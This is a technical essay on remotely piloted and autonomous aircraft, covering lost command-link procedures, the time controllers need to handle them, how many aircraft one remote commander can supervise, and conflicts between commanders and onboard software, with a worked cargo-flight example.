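Under US rules this decision belongs to the pilot in command, but pilots and controllers do not entirely agree on how freely a commander may act without asking. In one of Hayashi and colleagues' runs, with heavy traffic and the longest delay, the remote pilot twice tried to request a turn away from an intruder, but other calls blocked both attempts. The pilot turned first and told the controller afterwards. This did not worry the pilot as long as he or she could manoeuvre first, and the other remote pilots generally seemed to agree. A controller from another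 session thought that any instrument flight that turned without asking could cause a serious problem, because it might enter a busy stream of traffic or a neighbouring controller's sector.

Both views are reasonable, because the pilot was thinking about one intruder and the controller about all the traffic. If each call on the invented busy frequency has a 23% chance of overlapping with another, this would happen to two calls in a row about 5% of the time. A reserved ground line would help more than a stricter rule about asking, since this pilot had already tried to ask.

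Software that handles the radio should have narrower authority to refuse instructions than the commander has. It could reasonably answer "unable" when the aircraft cannot physically comply, or when the instruction would break a fixed limit that the commander approved before departure, such as a minimum height over terrain. If the objection depends on judgement, as with the storm, the software should pass the question to the commander.

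The controller may not be able to wait for the commander's answer. If the turn is safe for the next few minutes, the software should begin it while asking the commander, because the controller may know about traffic that the aircraft's sensors cannot detect. The commander then has about three minutes to arrange the turn back.

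## When the link to the commander is lost

If the command link fails during those three minutes, nobody on the ground can turn the aircraft back from the storm. The controller can move other aircraft out of the way, and Sakakeeny and colleagues point out that the commander can still share information with controllers and other pilots by telephone or other means. But the aircraft itself has to avoid flights that the controller does not direct, including any other unmanned aircraft that has lost its link.

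The software gains this authority because nobody else can exercise it. It has no more information than it had before the link was lost, and nobody can send it new instructions, so the operator has to decide in advance where the aircraft will go, what it may change on the way and where it will land.

Wolter, Davikoff and Rorie (2023), in *Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles (PAAV) Tabletop 4 Final Report*, discussed lost links with six pilots, six controllers and a dispatcher. The commander has to load a contingency plan in advance and revise it after every route change, which is a lot of work by hand. On the cargo flight, the detour around the storm makes the original plan out of date, because flying directly from the detour to the destination might take the aircraft through the storm.

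An aircraft following an outdated plan can surprise its commander and air traffic controllers. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively cite reports of aircraft that left their assigned altitudes or turned unexpectedly after losing their links. They also mention an unmanned US Navy helicopter, a Fire Scout, that flew into restricted airspace around Washington, DC, in 2010.

### From a fading link to a landing

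A link often weakens before it fails. Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, compare this to a telephone call on a train entering a tunnel, when some words still get through for a while. The usual sequence has six steps.

1. Detection. The aircraft and the ground station notice that messages are missing. The FAA counts the failure of either direction as a lost link, so a commander may still see the aircraft's position but be unable to change its course.
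2. Waiting. The aircraft continues on its route in case the link recovers. A 2020 draft from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets this wait at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, and at four minutes elsewhere.
3. Signalling. The aircraft changes its transponder code to 7400.
4. Continuing. The aircraft usually stays on its route a little longer, so that controllers can move other traffic.
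5. Contingency route. The aircraft follows the plan that the commander loaded earlier.
6. Landing. The aircraft lands without help, unless the link returns first.

With a shorter wait, the controller learns of a lost link sooner but gets more false alarms. If outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 seconds, 37% of outages outlast a 30-second wait, but only about one in 3,000 outlasts a four-minute wait. Near an airport, where aircraft fly close together and turn often, the earlier warning is probably worth the extra false alarms.

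Transponders already had codes for radio failure (7600) and emergencies (7700). The *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020) from CANSO, an association of air traffic service providers, argues that neither fits a lost link, because the aircraft's own systems still keep it stable. A separate code also lets the aircraft signal if its situation gets worse, for example if an engine fails. The UK CAA's *CAP 493 Supplementary Instruction* (2026) adds 7400, the lost-link code, to the British list of special codes.

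On US controllers' screens, "LLNK" or "LL" replaces the transponder code. The code indicates that the link has failed but not where the aircraft will go. The FAA's instructions, reprinted in PointSixtyFive's *5-2-6. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, then require the controller to find the lost-link procedure in the aircraft's certificate or authorisation.

US guidance from RTCA, which Sakakeeny and colleagues summarise, sets a standard procedure for arriving aircraft. The aircraft flies to the end of its last clearance and completes any standard arrival route it has joined. It then goes to the start of the published approach in its flight plan, flies that approach and lands. ICAO's draft is similar and builds on the procedures for manned aircraft with failed radios, which controllers already know.

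The aircraft may be able to land only at certain airports. Sakakeeny and colleagues assumed that it would need the most precise class of instrument landing system, because nobody on board can look for the runway. Fort Worth Alliance, the cargo airport they studied, had such a system at only one end of one runway, and regulators had certified these systems only for aircraft with crews. If the cargo flight's small destination airport has no such system, the aircraft needs an approved substitute, perhaps using cameras and satellite navigation, or a plan to divert to another airport.

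International standards are not yet in force. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), which covers command links, gives 26 November 2026 as the date it becomes applicable. But Diotalevi, who represents controllers on ICAO's panel for remotely piloted aircraft, reported in 2024 that ICAO had postponed the standards for these aircraft to November 2028, partly because procedures for the command link were unclear.

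### How long controllers need

Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, measured how long controllers take to deal with a lost link in cruising flight. In this FAA simulation, ten working controllers each handled a high-altitude sector based on airspace near Oakland, California, without the assistant who often helps at a busy position. Each completed 14 scenarios of about 30 minutes, including one with no lost link and one in which the aircraft kept to its flight plan.

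In the other twelve, the controller learned the aircraft's new route either one or four minutes after code 7400 appeared. The aircraft turned off its old route two or four minutes after that. The controller received the new route in one of three ways: the remote pilot read it out over the radio, a researcher playing a supervisor handed over a printed sheet, or the computer displayed it for the controller to accept with a click. The controller had to enter the route in the air traffic computer, which uses it to notify neighbouring sectors.

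| How the route arrived | Average time to first entry | Average time to final entry | Workload from the lost link (1–10) | Effectiveness of delivery (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's voice | 105 seconds | 228 seconds | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Printed sheet | 43 | 110 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Automated message | 58 | 63 | 3.5 | 8.8 |

When the pilot read out the route, controllers took on average nearly two minutes longer to enter it than the shorter warning allowed, so many were still typing after the aircraft had turned. Nearly all entries took seven minutes or less, but the slowest took over ten. Thompson and colleagues recommended giving controllers the route within two minutes of the signal and having the aircraft wait at least four more minutes before turning, especially without automation.

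The evidence for four minutes comes mainly from these entry times and from the controllers' comments. Their safety ratings were inconsistent. With the longer warning, they rated their handling of the lost link as safer (9.0 against 8.7 out of 10) but the whole operation as slightly less safe (8.4 against 8.7). Aircraft came too close together only three times in the whole study, never involving the aircraft with the lost link. Controllers might need longer in practice, because in the study they knew the delays in advance and dealt with only one lost link at a time, and some thought the traffic was easier than in their usual work.

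Controllers generally wanted to know the route as soon as possible. But when the pilot read it out after one minute, they rated overall safety at 6.9, compared with 8.5 after four minutes. They may have needed the extra time to get ready to write down seven route elements. Controllers also did better when they could not talk to the pilot, but every run with radio contact also involved dictating the route, so the contact itself may not have been the cause.

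An automated message solves most of this if the controller sees it. One controller never entered the new route because he missed the small "T" that marked it on the screen. MITRE, a US research organisation, has proposed that remote pilots send their contingency routes to the air traffic system as data, with different routes for different failures. The controller's computer could then display the right route as soon as code 7400 appeared.

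Thompson and colleagues had the aircraft turn at a fix, a named point on its route, instead of after a set time. A controller can enter a fix immediately, but with a timer the turning point is uncertain and the entry may need several corrections. A fix also makes it easier for the operator to plan a route that avoids restricted airspace.

### Turning back, carrying on or landing

Fern, Rorie and Shively tested how much the choice of contingency procedure affects controllers. Twelve retired controllers managed busy traffic into Los Angeles while one unmanned aircraft, modelled on the Predator, crossed their sector. Each worked ten 17-minute runs, two for each of these conditions:

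- nothing went wrong;
- the link failed, and the aircraft turned back after one minute;
- the link failed, and the aircraft turned back after eight minutes;
- the link failed, and the aircraft kept its course but changed height by 1,000 feet after one minute;
- the oil pressure dropped, and the aircraft immediately descended through the traffic to an emergency landing.

The researchers found no significant differences in losses of separation, workload, or the time and distance that other aircraft flew through the sector. Controllers averaged 0.6 losses of separation per run. The average was highest when the aircraft turned back after one minute (0.83) and, surprisingly, lowest when it made an emergency landing (0.46).

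Controllers preferred keeping the course, followed by the late turn back, the early turn back and the emergency landing, whether they ranked the four contingencies by safety, efficiency or workload.

The lack of measurable differences is weak evidence that the procedure doesn't matter. All twelve controllers had worked in this airspace before, the traffic contained no planned conflicts, and the remote pilot called them after every failure. The procedures were already in use, and most were designed to limit disruption. The study did not include a very disruptive procedure, such as one where the aircraft starts circling as soon as it loses its link. The controllers' preferences fit well with the FAA's results, since controllers in both studies wanted time to prepare before a large manoeuvre.

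### A fixed route or a new one

The best argument for a fixed plan is that the controller has to know where the aircraft with the lost link is going, because it is the only one the controller can't move. With a fixed plan, the commander can telephone the controller to say where the aircraft will be in ten minutes, and the next sector can prepare. Software that keeps looking for a better route could undo these preparations. If the controller moves an airliner north to make room and the software then switches to a better route to the north, it creates a new conflict. Controllers in Wolter and colleagues' study said they must either receive the plan immediately or be able to predict what the aircraft will do.

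Replanning on board is valuable because a fixed plan contains only what people knew when they last updated it. Since then, a storm may have spread across the route, or a headwind may have used up the fuel reserve. A fixed plan would let controllers predict exactly where the aircraft will go, but following it could take the aircraft into the storm.

Sakakeeny and colleagues provide evidence for both sides. They simulated 99 flights by a Cessna 208 into Fort Worth Alliance, with eleven flights, ten minutes apart, on each of nine routes. The simulation included recorded tracks of about 4,700 real flights from one day in January 2022. They counted how many other aircraft came within 1,000 feet vertically and either 5 or 3 nautical miles horizontally of the Cessna. On the route from Shreveport, to the south-east, the standard lost-link rule sent the aircraft straight over Dallas–Fort Worth International,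 one of the world's busiest airports.

| Route from Shreveport | Median number of aircraft within 5 miles | Within 3 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flight plan | 7 | 5 |
| Standard lost-link route | 8 | 6 |
| Detour around the busy airspace | 4 | 3 |

The detour halved the number of conflicts, so a simple standard route can be a poor choice. Flights on the same route had between zero and eight conflicts, which suggests that the best choice depends on the traffic at the time. This favours replanning, if the software can get accurate information about traffic far ahead.

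But the researchers drew the detour in advance, so an operator could load it as a fixed plan. The recorded aircraft also could not react to the Cessna, so the counts show how many aircraft would have to move. A controller who knows the route can move many of them in time. If the Cessna chose its own route, it might meet fewer aircraft but give the controller less chance to move them.

The best compromise for the cargo flight is probably a fixed route with one or two alternatives that the controller also has. The aircraft could leave the route to avoid a collision, high ground or a storm, and would then rejoin it or take a listed alternative. The list has to be short because the controller must keep traffic clear of every route the aircraft might still choose.

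### When only the controller can reach the aircraft

The controller's radio may still reach the aircraft after the command link fails, but if the aircraft only relays speech to the ground station, nobody hears the call. The controller and the commander can still speak by telephone, and the controller can warn other pilots on the frequency. If the operator has a ground radio near the small airport, the commander could also use it to tell local pilots that the aircraft is coming.

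If the software can understand spoken instructions, the controller could direct the aircraft while the commander cannot. The commander could stay on the telephone to warn the controller about fuel or faults, or to ask the controller to pass on an order. If the software cannot reply by voice, it could acknowledge an instruction by making the aircraft's symbol flash on the radar screen, as pilots do when their transmitters fail.

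This arrangement needs strict limits, because the controller would be steering an aircraft without knowing everything about its condition. Ordinary voice radio also cannot verify who is speaking. A commander might notice a suspicious instruction from an impostor, but when the link is lost, only the software can check it. The software could accept headings and heights within limits that the commander approved before departure, follow them for a few minutes, and then return to the contingency route unless the controller renews them.

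### When the link comes back

According to Sakakeeny and colleagues, a lost-link event continues after the signal returns, because the commander and the controller still have to agree on how the aircraft will return to its normal plan or to another route. Pilots in Wolter and colleagues' workshop expected a lost link to reduce their work on that aircraft at first, but could not predict how much work they would have when the link returned.

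One danger is that a ground station may store a command it could not deliver and send it when the link recovers, by which time the command may be unsafe. According to a paper for the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, ICAO's security requirements for command links include protection against replay, in which an attacker records a message and sends it again. That protection might not stop a stored command, because the aircraft has never received it before. Every command should therefore carry an expiry time, perhaps ten seconds for a change of height.

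The commander's information about the flight may also be out of date. The map may still show the aircraft where it was when the link failed, and the controller may have moved other traffic since then. A safe procedure for resuming control could have five steps.

1. The ground station deletes all unsent commands.
2. The aircraft stays on its contingency route until the link has worked for, say, 30 seconds without a break, so that control does not pass back and forth over a weak link.
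3. The aircraft reports its position, height, fuel, faults and route, and what it did during the outage.
4. The commander asks the controller for a new clearance, or agrees to continue on the contingency route.
5. The commander explicitly takes control, and only then does the aircraft stop sending code 7400.

The aircraft also needs a short list of urgent commands it will accept before the procedure is complete, such as an order to climb away from a runway.

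### A link lost two minutes before a turn

Suppose the cargo aircraft has passed the storm and is 60 nautical miles from its destination along its cleared route. The route turns right at the fix ALPHA, two minutes ahead, and reaches the fix BRAVO nine minutes later. If the link fails, the contingency plan is to follow the cleared route to BRAVO and then go to the start of the published approach.

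| Time after the failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The link fails just as the commander sends a cleared descent to 6,000 feet. |
| 0:20 | The ground station sounds an alarm, and the commander telephones the controller. |
| 1:00 | The controller learns that the aircraft will turn at ALPHA and leave its cleared route at BRAVO. |
| 2:00 | The aircraft turns at ALPHA. |
| 4:00 | The four-minute wait ends, and the aircraft changes its code to 7400. |
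| 11:00 | The aircraft leaves its cleared route at BRAVO. |

The aircraft should make the turn at ALPHA because the controller has already cleared it and expects it. If the controller now needs the aircraft to fly straight on, it is too late to instruct it, and the controller has about a minute to move the other traffic instead. Without the telephone call, the controller would have had no explanation until the code appeared two minutes after the turn. With a 30-second wait, the code would have appeared 90 seconds before the turn.

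ALPHA would be a poor place to leave the cleared route, because the controller would have only one minute's notice. A plan that does not rely on the telephone should allow four minutes for the wait, two for the route to reach the controller and four for the controller to prepare. The aircraft covers almost 32 nautical miles in those ten minutes. BRAVO is about 35 miles away, which leaves one minute to spare.

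If the link returned after eight minutes, the cargo aircraft would be 25 miles further on. Because the descent never began, the controller might have sent another aircraft underneath it at 7,000 feet. If the ground station then delivered the stored command, the cargo aircraft would descend through the other aircraft's altitude. If the command expired after ten seconds, the cargo aircraft would reject it and stay level while the commander asked for a new clearance.

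On this flight, however, the link stays down past BRAVO. The aircraft follows the published approach to the small airport, using its own sensors to detect local traffic, while the commander tries to warn the pilots there by telephone and ground radio. When the link returns, the aircraft is on its final approach, and the commander has too little time to complete the five steps before it lands.

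## One commander with several aircraft

While the link is down, the commander may spend several minutes on the telephone about one aircraft. If the same person were responsible for three others, those aircraft would have to rely on their software alone during that time. Operators still want one commander to supervise several aircraft because this spreads the cost of a pilot over more flights. Engineers call the general arrangement an m:N operation, in which m commanders together manage a larger number, N, of aircraft.

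### Fan-out

The simplest estimate of how many aircraft one commander can handle is called fan-out:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

NT is the time an aircraft can be left alone, and IT is the time the commander must then spend on it before leaving it again. The added 1 is the aircraft the commander is currently dealing with. If each aircraft can be left for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the commander can deal with six others in the meantime, so the fan-out is seven.

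Seven aircraft would take up all of the commander's time, since seven turns of 20 seconds fill the whole 140-second cycle. They would also have to need attention strictly in turn. In practice two will sometimes need it at once, and one of them has to wait. A corrected formula adds the waiting time, WT:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With a wait of 20 seconds, this gives 120/40 + 1, or four aircraft.

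The correction is exact if the commander is busy during the wait, for example spending 20 seconds working out where the aircraft is and what it was doing. If the aircraft is only queueing, four aircraft occupy the commander for 80 seconds of each 160-second cycle, and the formula underestimates how many aircraft one commander can handle.

Robots with better software need less attention, which raises fan-out. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) describes fan-out as the inverse of the share of time a person spends on one robot. In a remote search task in *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan for itself and 1.66 for one that could not. People therefore spent about 43% of their time on the first robot and 60% on the second. Fan-out also depends heavily on the job. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports Olson and Wood's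 finding that the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight.

The corrected formula is circular, because the waiting time itself depends on the number of aircraft. Calculating the waiting time requires a model of the queue.

### A queue for the radio

*A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) models one part of the job, talking to controllers. In the model, a remote pilot supervises air taxis flying between San José and San Francisco. A northbound flight requires seven calls, such as a request to depart or to cross an airport's airspace. The pilot can make only one call at a time, so other calls must wait.

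The model assumes that calls fall due at random and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution. Utilisation, the share of time the pilot is busy, is then

ρ = λs

where λ is the rate at which calls fall due and s is the average length of a call. The mean wait before a call begins is

s × ρ/(1 − ρ)

On average, a call waits for as long as one call lasts at 50% utilisation, and four times as long at 80%. Saephan and Sadler estimated λ by simulating 1,000 half-hour periods for each number of aircraft.

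| Aircraft | Calls per minute | Utilisation | Mean wait | Calls that start at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.28 | 6 seconds | 72% |
| 8 | 2.3 | 0.55 | 17 seconds | 45% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.68 | 30 seconds | 32% |
| 12 | 3.5 | 0.80 | 56 seconds | 20% |

The mean wait rises by 11 seconds when the number of aircraft goes from four to eight, and by another 39 seconds when it goes from eight to twelve. A wait matters most when an aircraft needs permission to enter controlled airspace, because it may reach the boundary before its pilot can ask. In one simulated period with twelve aircraft, the pilot was on the radio for eleven and a half minutes without a break, compared with a longest stretch of 59 seconds in an example with four aircraft.

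Earlier research found that operators' performance suffers when utilisation rises above 70% or falls below 40%. By that standard, six to ten aircraft would be acceptable. Saephan and Sadler caution that nobody has established whether these limits apply to m:N operations.

The model also leaves out every task except the radio and assumes that the pilot can switch between aircraft instantly. If switching takes five seconds before each call, utilisation with eight aircraft rises from 55% to about 74%, and the mean wait rises from 17 seconds to nearly a minute. With twelve aircraft, calls fall due faster than the pilot can make them, so the queue keeps growing. The 70% ceiling then allows seven aircraft instead of ten, still counting only radio work. A slow voice link would lengthen each call further.

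The assumption that call lengths follow an exponential distribution errs in the other direction, by overstating the wait. Real calls varied much less in length, averaging 13.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 4.9 seconds when pilots had twelve aircraft. Allowing for this cuts the mean wait for twelve aircraft from 56 seconds to about 32. Utilisation does not change, so the pilot would still be over the ceiling.

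### Voice and datalink

The call lengths came from an experiment that Sadler and colleagues ran in September 2022. Twelve licensed pilots supervised four or twelve simulated air taxis on the same route. They spoke to controllers, exchanged text messages with them over a datalink, or did both.

With twelve aircraft, the pilots rated their workload near the top of the scale. Changing from voice to datalink did not significantly reduce it. Pilots responded much faster by voice but made the most errors with it. They often used the wrong call sign or spoke on the wrong frequency, even with only four aircraft.

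Datalink helped less than might be expected because, although a written message can wait without blocking anyone else, the pilot still has to notice it, work out which aircraft it concerns and answer it. Typing instead of speaking mostly changes the form of this work, but software that sent routine requests by itself would remove some of it.

Saephan and Sadler excluded 42 of the 1,117 recorded voice calls from their averages because they did not follow the standard sequence. In 12 of these, the pilot combined several calls. In 26, the pilot did not read back the controller's answer, which saves time but removes a safety check.

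### Traffic conflicts on more than one aircraft

An aircraft that needs to avoid traffic cannot wait for a routine call to finish. Rorie, Monk and colleagues (*Multi-UAS HITL*, 2018) tested how well pilots avoid traffic when controlling one, three or five simulated aircraft similar to the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military UAS. The aircraft circled over assigned areas while other traffic came into conflict with them. The pilots had ordinary detect-and-avoid displays and no extra automation for managing several aircraft. A corrective alert sounded 55 seconds before a loss of well clear, and a warning sounded 25 seconds before.

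| Measure | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response to a corrective alert | 15.9 seconds | 16.9 seconds | 17.2 seconds |
| Average response to a warning | 8.6 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Losses of well clear attributed to pilots | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tasks completed, out of 18 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Average time spent circling after a task was over | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 211 seconds |

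The pilots protected their aircraft from traffic but fell behind on routine work. With five aircraft instead of three, a 67% increase, they completed only 36% more tasks. In a cargo operation, similar delays might cause aircraft to descend late or fly on towards a storm because nobody has asked for a detour. Pilots also found the work tiring, and one called five aircraft "definitely the workload max".

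The low number of losses is encouraging, with two reservations. Rorie and colleagues excluded one pilot who responded very slowly and had an unusually high rate of losses, so the results cover only the other fifteen. The most difficult encounters, in which two aircraft had conflicts at the same time, could also have been more urgent. Every such pair began with a corrective alert, which left time to spare. Pilots took 28 to 30 seconds on average to respond for an aircraft that they had not selected on the screen. If both conflicts had begun with a warning, a 28-second response would have come after the loss of well clear.

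Rorie and colleagues proposed a standing agreement that if the commander is already dealing with an alert on one aircraft when a second aircraft comes into conflict, the second aircraft's software may avoid the traffic by itself. The rule is sensible because it takes authority from the commander only when the commander is too busy to use it. However, the ground station must send the second aircraft a signal that the commander is occupied, which a slow or broken link could prevent.

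### Why ten aircraft are not like four

Switching between aircraft takes time and creates new ways to make mistakes. In 2022, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center had one operator control two small aircraft at once, one real and one simulated. In *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues report that pop-up alerts got in the way during switching, and that the operator needed to know more about the aircraft that was not selected. They recommend switching with a single click, marking the selected aircraft clearly and making the operator confirm which aircraft it is before sending a command. Otherwise the operator could send a correct command, such as a right turn, to the wrong aircraft.

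Researchers at Langley and the Florida Institute of Technology later studied larger numbers of aircraft and presented the work at a conference in January 2026. According to Aerospace America's *Autonomous aircraft ops may be limited by number of human operators* (2026), they showed operators still pictures of a ground station display with ten aircraft. The operators thought monitoring ten would leave them much less attention for the rest of the station. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new display. In simulations with several aircraft, operators reported that they could concentrate on only one problem at a time and would have to leave routine flying to the automation.

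The operators gave opinions about pictures of ten aircraft, and the comparison does not identify a limit between four and ten. One consultant who heard the presentation took it to mean that more than four aircraft would be a problem, but the evidence does not show this. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told Aerospace America that the number depends on what the operator has to do.

The change in the task also appeared in an experiment with small drones. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced drone pilots use a three-dimensional map in a headset to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers occasionally paused the simulation to ask the pilots what was happening.

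| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for awareness of the drones' status (out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (out of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots often improved the routes by hand when they had five drones, but with fifteen they mostly left the drones alone until an alert sounded. The larger fleet still inspected more points in total, about 480 compared with 200. One pilot said that he would be comfortable with five in the real world but would fly fifteen only in a simulator. Six pilots are too few to set a limit on fleet size, but the drop in their awareness between five and ten drones fits what the Langley operators expected.

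### Three air taxis for each supervisor

Some companies have chosen a lower number for aircraft that carry passengers. Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), written with its subsidiary Wisk, makes each "multi-vehicle supervisor" responsible for up to three self-flying air taxis. The supervisor checks their planned routes for hazards, can select another route from a database, and speaks to controllers, but does not fly the aircraft. The supervisor can also override an aircraft's planned actions, unless it has lost its link.

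These arrangements shorten the time a commander spends on each aircraft, since choosing a stored route is quicker than drawing one. But Boeing lists three aircraft per commander as an assumption and expects the number to rise as the business matures.

Wisk and NASA ran a simulation, announced in July (Wisk, 2026), in which Wisk's supervisors each managed three aircraft on instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, south of San Francisco. The supervisors spoke to air traffic controllers in a NASA control-tower simulator, and the controllers used their existing tools and procedures. The scenarios included normal flights and emergencies. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the researchers measured response times, task delays, situation awareness and workload.

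Wisk said the simulation substantiated the feasibility of one supervisor for three aircraft, but its announcement gave no results for any of these measures. Without them, we cannot judge how much spare capacity the supervisors had, or how they coped when two aircraft had problems at the same time. The claim is plausible for the radio at least, because extrapolating Saephan and Sadler's figures down to three aircraft gives a utilisation of about 21%, which leaves time for other work.

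### Do exceptions set the limit?

NASA's working group on m:N operations has suggested that the number of aircraft matters less than the number of exceptions, events that require a person to step in. On this view, a hundred aircraft that never need help are easier to supervise than two that constantly do.

The best evidence for this comes from *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), which tested pilots from the drone delivery company Wing on a simulator of its delivery system over Dallas–Fort Worth. Each pilot supervised about 25 to 30 drones in flight for an hour and later 80 to 100 for another hour. During each hour, one crewed aircraft came near the drones, then two others did, and finally the weather turned bad. Adams and colleagues estimated the pilots' workload from sensor recordings of their heart rate, eye movements, speech and muscle activity.

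Workload did not differ significantly between the two fleet sizes and generally stayed in the normal range. The pilots answered most questions about the situation well. Adams and colleagues concluded that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft make a pilot perform worse.

That conclusion is too broad. Only six pilots flew with the larger fleet, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. All six flew with it second, so practice could have hidden some of the extra difficulty. Most importantly, both fleets had the same number of scripted events. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, navigation failures rose in proportion to the number of drones, and so did the need for pilots to step in. Workload stayed level in the first experiment and rose in the second. This supports the working group's suggestion that exceptions cause the work, although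 the two experiments differed in many other ways.

The number of aircraft matters because more aircraft usually bring more problems for the commander to solve. Suppose each aircraft has a problem every two hours on average, and each problem takes five minutes to solve. While a commander with three aircraft deals with one problem, there is about an 8% chance that another aircraft develops one too. With ten aircraft the chance is 31%, even though solving problems would take up only 42% of the commander's time.

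### A storm that reaches every aircraft

That calculation assumes that the problems are independent. A large weather system can give every aircraft the same problem at once.

In the Wing experiment, the pilot was expected to pause the whole operation when the weather report changed to high winds or low cloud. One decision covered all the drones, whether there were 30 or 100, and the pilots' workload did not rise significantly. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that the pilots' situation awareness was initially lowest in this part of the test.

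A cargo aircraft in cruise cannot pause. Suppose one commander has several of them, each 40 nautical miles from a different storm in the same system and flying at 190 knots. Every aircraft needs its own detour, and every detour needs a clearance. If the commander takes 90 seconds to check a route, obtain the clearance and approve the turn, the aircraft turn at these times:

| Aircraft | Time of turn | Distance from the storm | Turn needed to pass 20 miles away |
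|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 minutes | 35 miles | 35 degrees |
| Second | 3 minutes | 30 miles | 41 degrees |
| Third | 4.5 minutes | 26 miles | 51 degrees |
| Fourth | 6 minutes | 21 miles | 72 degrees |
| Fifth | 7.5 minutes | 16 miles | Too late |

This commander can handle at most four aircraft, even if none of them needed help in the previous five hours. The limit depends on how many aircraft are affected at once, how much time each one takes and how much time is available. The number affected matters as much as the time per aircraft in the cargo operation, but it hardly matters in the delivery operation, where one order covers all the affected aircraft.

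An operator could raise the limit by making one decision cover several cargo aircraft. If they are following one another, the controller might clear them all along the same detour. The commander could also get clearance in advance for them to circle before reaching the weather. Otherwise, each aircraft's software should account for the length of the queue when estimating how soon the commander will answer, because the rule for when to ask depends on that time.

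Another approach is to spread each commander's aircraft across different regions, so that one storm affects only one or two of them. The commander would then deal with more controllers on more frequencies, and the air taxi pilots already made mistakes with frequencies on a single route. Spreading the aircraft out would also not protect against a failure at the ground station, which could cut the links to all of them at once.

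### Sharing aircraft among a team

A team of pilots can shorten waits by sharing the work. Suppose two pilots have twelve air taxis between them. If each has six, Saephan and Sadler's model gives a mean wait of about 10 seconds for a radio call. If either pilot can make the next call for any of the twelve, the standard formula for a two-server queue gives about 3 seconds, because one pilot no longer sits idle while calls wait for the other.

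The gain depends on both pilots knowing what all twelve aircraft are doing. If a pilot needs about six extra seconds on each call to find this out, the wait returns to 10 seconds. Sharing every task may therefore not be worthwhile. It would probably be better for each commander to keep a fixed group of aircraft and hand one over only when a problem will take a long time.

Boeing and NASA's Langley centre disagree about which aircraft to hand over when one has a problem. In Boeing's concept, the supervisor keeps the aircraft with the emergency and may hand the others to colleagues. Langley's plan for flying several small aircraft, as Aptima summarises it, is to hand over the "unhealthy" one so that one person can concentrate on it.

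Under Boeing's method, the commander who saw the emergency begin keeps that aircraft and hands over the others. This takes two routine handovers with three aircraft but nine with ten, all during the emergency. Langley's method hands over the failing aircraft instead, which takes only one handover but requires the new commander to learn about the failure quickly. A commander of three aircraft should probably keep one that is on fire, but a slow fuel leak leaves time to brief another commander. In either case, both commanders and the controller need to know who has the aircraft, and the first commander should remain responsible until the second has confirmed taking it.

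A team can also divide the work by type. Wisk's *Putting the Human into Autonomous Flight with Human Oversight* describes a fleet manager who schedules and dispatches the aircraft and a hospitality manager who answers passengers' calls, which leaves the supervisor to watch the flights and talk to controllers. This reduces interruptions without anyone having to hand over aircraft. But the fleet manager still has to tell the supervisor when a landing site closes, so coordination adds back some of the work saved.

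### Boredom

A commander with too little to do can also perform badly, so the earlier research set a minimum utilisation of 40% as well as a maximum. In the fan-out example, one aircraft takes up 14% of the commander's time, two take up 29%, three 43%, four 57% and five 71%. If both limits apply, the best number is three or four, and a commander who has a single reliable aircraft may be less alert than one who has three.

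A commander's average workload can look reasonable even if they are bored for ten minutes and overloaded for the next three. Saephan and Sadler compared simulated periods with the same number of aircraft and found that the periods with the lowest utilisation often had the longest queues, because several calls fell due together and then there were none for some time.

Adding aircraft to keep the commander busy would therefore be risky, since it would make the busy periods worse. An operator could instead stagger departures to spread out the calls. In quiet periods, the commander could also do useful work that they can stop as soon as an alert sounds, such as checking each aircraft's lost-link plan against its latest route.

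## Disagreement, override and taking over control

A commander who has spent a quiet hour checking lost-link plans may then have only seconds to override the aircraft. This happens at the fifth moment of the cargo flight, when the commander orders the aircraft to climb away from a runway that the aircraft's sensors show as clear.

### Where conflicts come from

The commander and the software can disagree because they have different information, for example when a local pilot has told the commander about a truck that the cameras have not detected. They may also be working toward different goals, as when the software is set to save fuel but the commander wants more distance from a storm. Or the commander may not know what the software is doing, and prepare for a landing that the aircraft has already abandoned.

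*Conflict prediction in human-machine systems* (2013), a thesis by Sergio Pizziol, explains that conflicts are possible because the person and the machine can both act. Their actions become inconsistent when one of them departs from the expected plan, when the person has misread the situation, or when both happen. Misinterpreted orders are especially hard to catch. Saget and colleagues point out that software may fail to interpret an order or may interpret it wrongly. If it fails to interpret the order, it can prompt the commander to repeat it. If it interprets the order wrongly, it detects no problem, and the commander finds out only when the aircraft moves.

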